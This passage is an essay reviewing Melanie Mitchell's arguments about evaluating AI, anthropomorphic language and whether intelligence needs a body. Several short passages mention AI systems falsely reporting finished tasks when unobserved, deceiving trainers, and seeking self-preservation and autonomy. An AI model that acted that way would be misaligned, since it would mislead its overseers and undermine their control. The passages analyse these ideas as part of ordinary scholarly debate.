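Mitchell describes one of these studies in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. The group gave simpler puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other models and asked them to produce the grid and state the rule. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

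The usual score can also make models look worse than they are. When the group showed them pictures of the grids instead of lists of numbers, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed because they misjudged the grid's size.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went further. They reasoned that somebody who has grasped a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, they asked models to do five other things:

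- write a program that carries out the rule
- tell correct examples from corrupted ones
- invent a new example
- repair a corrupted example
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tests on 21–58%. The models passed all five tests on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

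These drops are less dramatic than they look, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. Most of the failures therefore seem to be ordinary unreliability. Without the test that asked for a new example, the two rates were almost the same (15.0% and 14.4%).

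The models also often wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke the rule in another test. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and had to work out the rule again. The inconsistency therefore might not show a failure to understand, as it would seem to in a person. It's also unclear how people would do, because the team never gave the five tests to a group of ordinary volunteers. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

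The most useful result may be that the extra tests changed the ranking. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the usual score, 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi passed all five extra tests on 38.6% of puzzles and MiniMax on 20.6%. Anyone choosing between them for flexible work with rules would have picked the wrong model based on the usual score.

### Do benchmarks measure what their names promise?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the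 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but in general they did not.

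The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

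Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may explain scores on many of these tests. If so, Mitchell is right that the names mislead. But this would also be a problem for her argument about the first fallacy, because models that do better on one kind of test would tend to do better on many others too.

### Ducks, libraries and parrots

The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield defends the use of human terms in his book *These Strange New Minds*. Under his "Duck Test", if something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it's probably a duck and not invent elaborate arguments to the contrary. One practical reason to use human terms is that nobody can predict what a large language model will do by following billions of calculations, so "it knows this" or "it is trying to do that" may be the only description short enough to use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who commented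 on a draft of Mitchell's 2021 paper, had long defended talk of beliefs and goals on similar grounds.

Mitchell reviewed the book for the London weekly TLS (2025) and was not convinced. Her main objection is that people are too quick to see signs of a mind. In the 1960s, the chatbot Eliza turned users' words into replies like "Tell me more about X", and many users believed it understood them deeply. She also thinks Summerfield is unfair to people who doubt that today's models have minds, because he lumps them together with people who think no machine ever could.

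An alternative is to see language models as "cultural technologies", more like libraries than minds. Nobody would say that the Library of Congress knows more than any living person. Mitchell points out that the choice of words could matter in court, since a person who reads a book doesn't infringe copyright, but a library that hosts illegal copies does. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended AI training by comparing it to his own reading of textbooks.

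But libraries don't write software or prove theorems, so this comparison can also mislead. So can dismissive names like "stochastic parrot", which suggests a system that repeats likely strings of words without understanding them. By McDermott's standard, anyone who uses the name should have to show that the model only repeats things, and that is much harder to show now that models solve open problems in mathematics.

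In The Yale Review, Mitchell traces the trouble back to the term "artificial intelligence", which she suggests could be called the field's original sin. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had wanted to call the field "complex information processing". That name doesn't refer to a human ability, but Simon still made overconfident forecasts in 1960.

### "Devious" and "scheming"

In March 2026, Mitchell complained to Riley that many people were describing AI systems as sentient, "devious" and "scheming", and that politicians were starting to believe these descriptions and base policy on them (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

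She has a strong case against "sentient", because there is no agreed test for it. But researchers can define "scheming" by what a model does. For example, they could say a model schemes if it falsely reports having finished a task, and does so more often when it has signs that nobody will check. They could still measure this behavior if they called it G0034 instead. Lawmakers have good reason to care about the result, whatever is going on inside the model.

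The word does suggest malice and long-term planning, which such a test wouldn't establish. Even the LessWrong reviewer, who accepts the phrase "AlphaGo's goal", concedes that human terms can get "dicey" in AI safety. The reviewer's example is the worry that training could produce a system that deceives its trainers, which people can see as a subtle technical problem only when they stop picturing the system as a person.

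### From alchemy to experiments

Mitchell ended the 2021 paper with five open questions. How can researchers measure progress toward general AI? How can they tell how hard a task is for machines, as opposed to people? How can they describe what AI systems do without fooling themselves and others? How far can the parts of human cognition, including emotions, goals and the body, be separated? How can people get better intuitions about what intelligence is?

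Mitchell compared the field to alchemy, as the computer scientist Terry Winograd had done in 1977 and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did forty years later. Winograd's comparison was partly a compliment, because others built chemistry from the data that alchemists had gathered. Trial and error has since worked far better in AI than she expected, but it hasn't produced the scientific understanding of intelligence she called for.

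Her later work says more about how to get there. In the NeurIPS essay she set out six principles, drawn largely from research on babies and animals, and Mitchell published a version in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in machines.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and use control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
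4. Try to find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish what a system is able to do from how it performs on a particular test.
6. Analyze failures and take negative results seriously.

Her favorite illustration is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression.

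Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a modern counterpart, which she thought was a real case. An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When the researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because something in their wording revealed the answers.

The principles are sensible, but AI moves too fast for some of them. Mitchell admires a long debate among psychologists about whether babies prefer helpful characters. A 2007 experiment suggested they do, but a replication across 37 laboratories found no such preference in 2024, 17 years later, and no AI model stays in use that long. Mitchell complains that people dismiss negative results about AI because the systems are improving so quickly. Rapid improvement doesn't justify ignoring a careful study, but it is a good reason to repeat the study on newer models before drawing conclusions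 about them.

Researchers could meet McDermott's challenge more directly if they found the computation behind an ability inside a network and showed that changing it changes the network's answers in the expected way. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she hopes for progress on this within five years, but in July 2026 she described the field as still fairly small and didn't think anybody had worked out the right way to do it.

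## Whether intelligence needs a body, emotions and common sense

Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She said on the Jim Rutt Show in 2021 that most of the hostile mail she got about the paper concerned this fallacy. She also cites this fallacy in attacking two well-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

### The mind as a computer

In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists began to describe the mind as a kind of computer that takes in information, stores and processes it, and produces behavior. On this view, the body handles input and output, and thinking happens in between.

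Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made this a founding principle of AI with their physical symbol system hypothesis (1976): "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a device, much like a digital computer, that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules. "Sufficient" means that such a device could be generally intelligent with the right program. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, must be such a device. Neural networks broke with this approach by learning the strengths of numerical connections instead of following rules about symbols. But Mitchell points out that their designers left out the body too, and compares today's networks to a brain in a vat.

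People who assume that intelligence is all in the brain may forecast AI by asking when computers will match the brain's hardware. Geoffrey Hinton once said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections and the biggest neural networks at the time had only billions, but he was sure "the hardware people will fix that".

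The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did the calculation more carefully in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A $10,000 chip could already perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

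Mitchell quotes the 10¹⁵ figure from Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) and adds, "No body needed!" Carlsmith does leave out the body, but he wasn't forecasting a date. He warned that the right software may be very hard to create, and that his estimate doesn't mean AI will match the brain anytime soon. He compared his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The builder learns how many bricks would be enough, but might need far fewer and still has to know how to build a bridge.

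### The evidence for embodied cognition

Supporters of embodied cognition believe the body is part of how people think, through perception, action and emotion. Some of Mitchell's evidence comes from neuroscience. The brain structures that control thinking have many connections to those that control the senses and movement, and abstract thought seems to reuse the brain's maps of the body and its surroundings, such as the ones people use to find their way around.

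Psychologists have also found that people understand many abstract concepts through mental models of physical things. Everyday language is further evidence, because it often describes abstract things in physical terms: prices rise, people grasp an idea, and a friend can be warm or distant. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* that people think in such metaphors as well as speak in them.

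On emotion, Mitchell's host, Jim Rutt, described a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Brain damage had largely destroyed the patient's emotions, and although he was still intelligent, he couldn't decide what to have for breakfast. Mitchell agreed that most of the evidence suggests intelligence needs emotion. Rutt accepted this for people but wondered how humanlike an AI has to be, and Mitchell said that was open to debate.

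Her critics' favorite counterexample was Stephen Hawking, who did brilliant physics while almost completely paralyzed. Mitchell finds this example specious, and it is weak evidence against her view. Hawking had walked, handled things and played for about twenty years before he became ill, and he never lost his sight or hearing. His case shows that a person can keep thinking without moving much, but not that someone who never had a working body could learn to think.

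Studies of the senses are harder to reconcile with the strong view. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people born with limited vision understood colors much as sighted people do. They must have learned a lot of this from language.

### Four claims under one name

Mitchell combines four claims that need separate evidence:

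- The body shapes human thought.
- Any intelligence needs a body.
- Computing power alone can't tell us when human-level AI will come.
- Intelligence can't be separated from humanlike emotions and goals.

Mitchell's evidence supports the claim about human thought well, and even the paper's critics tend to find that claim reasonable. But the evidence doesn't show that every intelligence needs a body, because it all comes from creatures that have one. In their workshop report, Millhouse and colleagues are more cautious than Mitchell. They write that nothing over and above the brain is responsible for intelligence, but that the brain is hard to understand without considering the body and surroundings it works in. This is sensible advice for people who study brains, but it leaves open whether someone could build a mind differently.

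The claim about computing power is right, and Carlsmith accepted it too, but it doesn't depend on embodiment. GPT-3 had about 175 billion connections, at least 500 times fewer than the brain, and it could write fluent prose while robots still had trouble opening unfamiliar doors. No one could have predicted from the number of connections which ability would come first.

The LessWrong post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* treats the body as extra computing hardware. If people use their eyes and hands to think about geometry, then matching a person might take 2, 10 or 100 times as much computing power as matching a brain. Even a factor of 100 would raise Carlsmith's estimate for the brain only to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a supercomputer could already do four times that in 2020. Commenters thought even a factor of 2 was too high. One estimated that the brain's synapses store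 344 terabytes and suggested that holding up three fingers adds little to that.

Another commenter better explained why a body might matter, arguing that it provides much better data, though not much more computing power. A baby who pushes a block and then doesn't push it learns what the push did, because nothing else has changed. Thousands of hours of video might not show cause and effect so clearly. The commenter added that a good simulation might work as well, and that the body need not look human.

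Whether intelligence needs a body depends on what counts as one. Richard Ngo, replying to the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". When he wrote, some AI systems already combined words with pictures, and game-playing programs perceived and acted. If that is enough, many machines have bodies of a sort, and Mitchell's objection to brains in vats no longer applies to them. If a body has to get hungry and tired, today's AI doesn't have one, but there is much less evidence that intelligence requires that kind of body.

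### Paperclips and climate control

Mitchell directs her claim about emotions and goals at two writers on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. He imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which invents ingenious ways of making them until it has used up all the Earth's resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines one that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

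Mitchell thinks these examples combine traits that may not go together. The systems are brilliant and have the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, but they lack basic common sense. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from emotions and cultural biases. In people, intelligence comes with desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and she doubts that anyone could separate them.

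This is a good objection to one reading of Russell's example. A system that thinks its users would be happy with an empty planet understands people so poorly that it would probably struggle to defeat them. But a system could also understand what people want and not care, as con artists do with their victims. Ngo accepted that advanced AI might have emotions, cultural biases, common sense and a strong sense of self, but pointed out that sociopaths have all of these. A superintelligent system could therefore have these traits and still be dangerous.

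The orthogonality thesis is also about which minds are possible, so facts about human minds can't refute it. The LessWrong reviewer agrees that a dangerous paperclip maximizer would need an accurate picture of the world, but sees no reason why it would have to adopt human values. A commenter's humbler example is a chess program that looks many moves ahead to protect its pawns and doesn't care about its king. The goal is silly, but the program would pursue it intelligently. (A chess program is a narrow system, though, and Mitchell's doubts are about general intelligence.)

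The user who shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a similar reply. Embodied cognition may show that creating a mind without a body is harder, but not that it's impossible, and an AI doesn't have to resemble a human mind. Even if intelligence did require emotions, they might make an AI more dangerous.

Replying to a reader, the LessWrong reviewer suggested a better argument on Mitchell's behalf, which is that a mind that is possible in principle may still be very hard to build. Companies train their models on what people have written, so a model learns what people value from the same text it uses to learn chemistry and planning. Its goals and understanding may therefore be entangled, which would make it extremely difficult to produce a system that cares only about paperclips. This is consistent with the reviewer's earlier observation that models pick up human biases by default.

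Researchers could test this by training such a model further toward a goal that no human has. If it kept all its abilities and pursued the new goal without restraint, its goals and understanding would be separable in practice, as Bostrom's argument requires. If the training damaged its understanding of the world, or if some concern for people kept coming back, that would support Mitchell's view. Good behavior in everyday use is weaker evidence, since a model could behave well just because it understands what its users expect.

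But entanglement wouldn't make AI safe. People have also written a lot about revenge, greed and conquest, and a model could learn those goals along with the nicer ones.

Mitchell is still not very worried about this kind of risk. The argument for it is that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. In an interview with Nordell (2025), *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, Mitchell called this argument a house of cards built on assumptions. She objected that people are intelligent as members of a society, while the argument assumes a superintelligent machine that stands outside society.

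Daniel Dennett shared much of Mitchell's skepticism about humanlike machines but took the risk more seriously. At the 2021 workshop that Mitchell opened, he warned that whatever their goals, artificial agents would have reasons to deceive people and secure their own autonomy. He proposed that AI systems only suggest solutions and leave people to choose among them.

### What language models know about bodies

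Large language models let researchers test how much a system can learn about human concepts without a body. Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,442 words as people had in two large surveys. Some questions were about emotion, size or how easy something is to imagine. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movements of body parts such as the legs or torso.

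For each type of rating, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows how often it did.

| Type of rating | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imaginability etc. | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
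| Senses | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The models did worst on movement, as one would expect if some knowledge comes from having a body. But this may just be because people write so little about how they move.

Training on images seemed to help. The more closely a rating was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained about 70% of the variation in the improvements. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained only 26%. The models also differed in ways other than training on images, and Gemini didn't reach the human standard on any sensory rating despite that training. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on movements of the foot and leg, which training on images probably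 doesn't do much to explain. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of these movements was 0.58, compared with 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that the results depend heavily on how the models are questioned. When they asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as color, emotion and movement, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The estimated ceiling, based on how well people agree with each other, was 0.89, and larger models came closer to it.

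They also gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. People given a word like "justice" often mention feelings and experiences, while the models mentioned emotions and inner states less and relied much more on related words. No model's answers had a correlation with people's above 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97, and larger models weren't reliably better. The ceiling compares one group of people with another, so a single person would also fall short of it, though probably by much less.

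The models therefore seem to have a lot of information about how concepts relate to bodies and feelings but not to use it as people do. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) write that psychologists increasingly think people form concepts from both bodily experience and language. The study's results fit this view and the claim that bodies shape human thought. They don't show that a mind has to work this way, since the same models that differ so much from people on "justice" can write software and do advanced mathematics.

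### The core knowledge of infants

Mitchell ended her 2021 paper by proposing that AI researchers learn from babies. She thought that to have common sense, machines would need the basic, perhaps innate, "core" knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes, objects and other living things. A baby is surprised, for example, if a solid object seems to pass through a wall. Machines would also need to form general concepts and draw analogies with earlier experience. She noted that Alan Turing had asked in 1950 why researchers shouldn't try to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's.

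Earlier researchers had tried to write common sense down. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project collected statements, for example that a person can't be in two places at once, and put them into logical form. In Mitchell's view, this didn't succeed. Large language models instead learned from text, and later from images, without a built-in theory of objects or people.

That route has worked much better than she expected. In 2021 the workshop report called it a mistake to believe that machine learning could extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. Five years later, Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that language captures "an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds", and that current models often seem to understand both. For common sense that people can put into words, the 2021 warning now looks too strong.

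Models may have common sense knowledge and still not use it. The robot model that lifted a pot properly only after testers told it to hold the handles could presumably have explained what handles are for. Like the models in the study of abstract nouns, it seems to have had knowledge that it didn't use without a prompt. Mitchell cites models' bizarre mistakes, which no person would make, as a sign that any internal models of the world they have "are not like ours". She is probably right, but this doesn't show that built-in core knowledge would fix the mistakes. More training or more practice in the world might also fix them.

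Her proposal looks strongest on efficiency. She told Nordell that machines train on about 5,000 times as many words as a child hears by age ten, and need vastly more energy. Children may have some built-in abilities, and they choose what to learn. A baby who drops Cheerios off a high chair is finding out how objects fall and how parents react. Mitchell described machines as passive by comparison, though this is less true of models that learn the rules of a game by trial and error or practice controlling a robot.

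### Mitchell's view in 2026

In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, but that having one "certainly makes learning more efficient". Her view had not changed much since 2021, when she said only that disembodied AI might be impossible and thought it very possible that people would one day build intelligent machines. She also told Riley that people owe their general abilities more to society than to their individual intelligence.

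In her Yale Review essay in June, Mitchell still criticized most of the field for treating bodies, inner drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. She wrote that the success of language models had encouraged the belief that a "pristine and rational" intelligence could be separated from the messy world of bodies, emotions and caring.

In July she told Quanta Magazine about a book by Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that mathematical ideas come from bodily metaphors and that having a body is an important part of understanding mathematics. Steven Strogatz replied that this might be mathematicians' only hope. The book's argument may well describe how people developed mathematics, but AI systems without bodies were already solving problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

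If a body only makes learning more efficient, developers can make up for the lack of one with more data and electricity. They have done this successfully with language and mathematics. It will be harder with physical skills that people rarely describe, and with moral judgment. Mitchell gave Nordell the example of the instruction to "do no harm". A child's vaccination hurts, but parents agree to it for the protection it gives. She wasn't sure a machine could learn to apply such a rule without taking part in the world, though she thought it might be possible.
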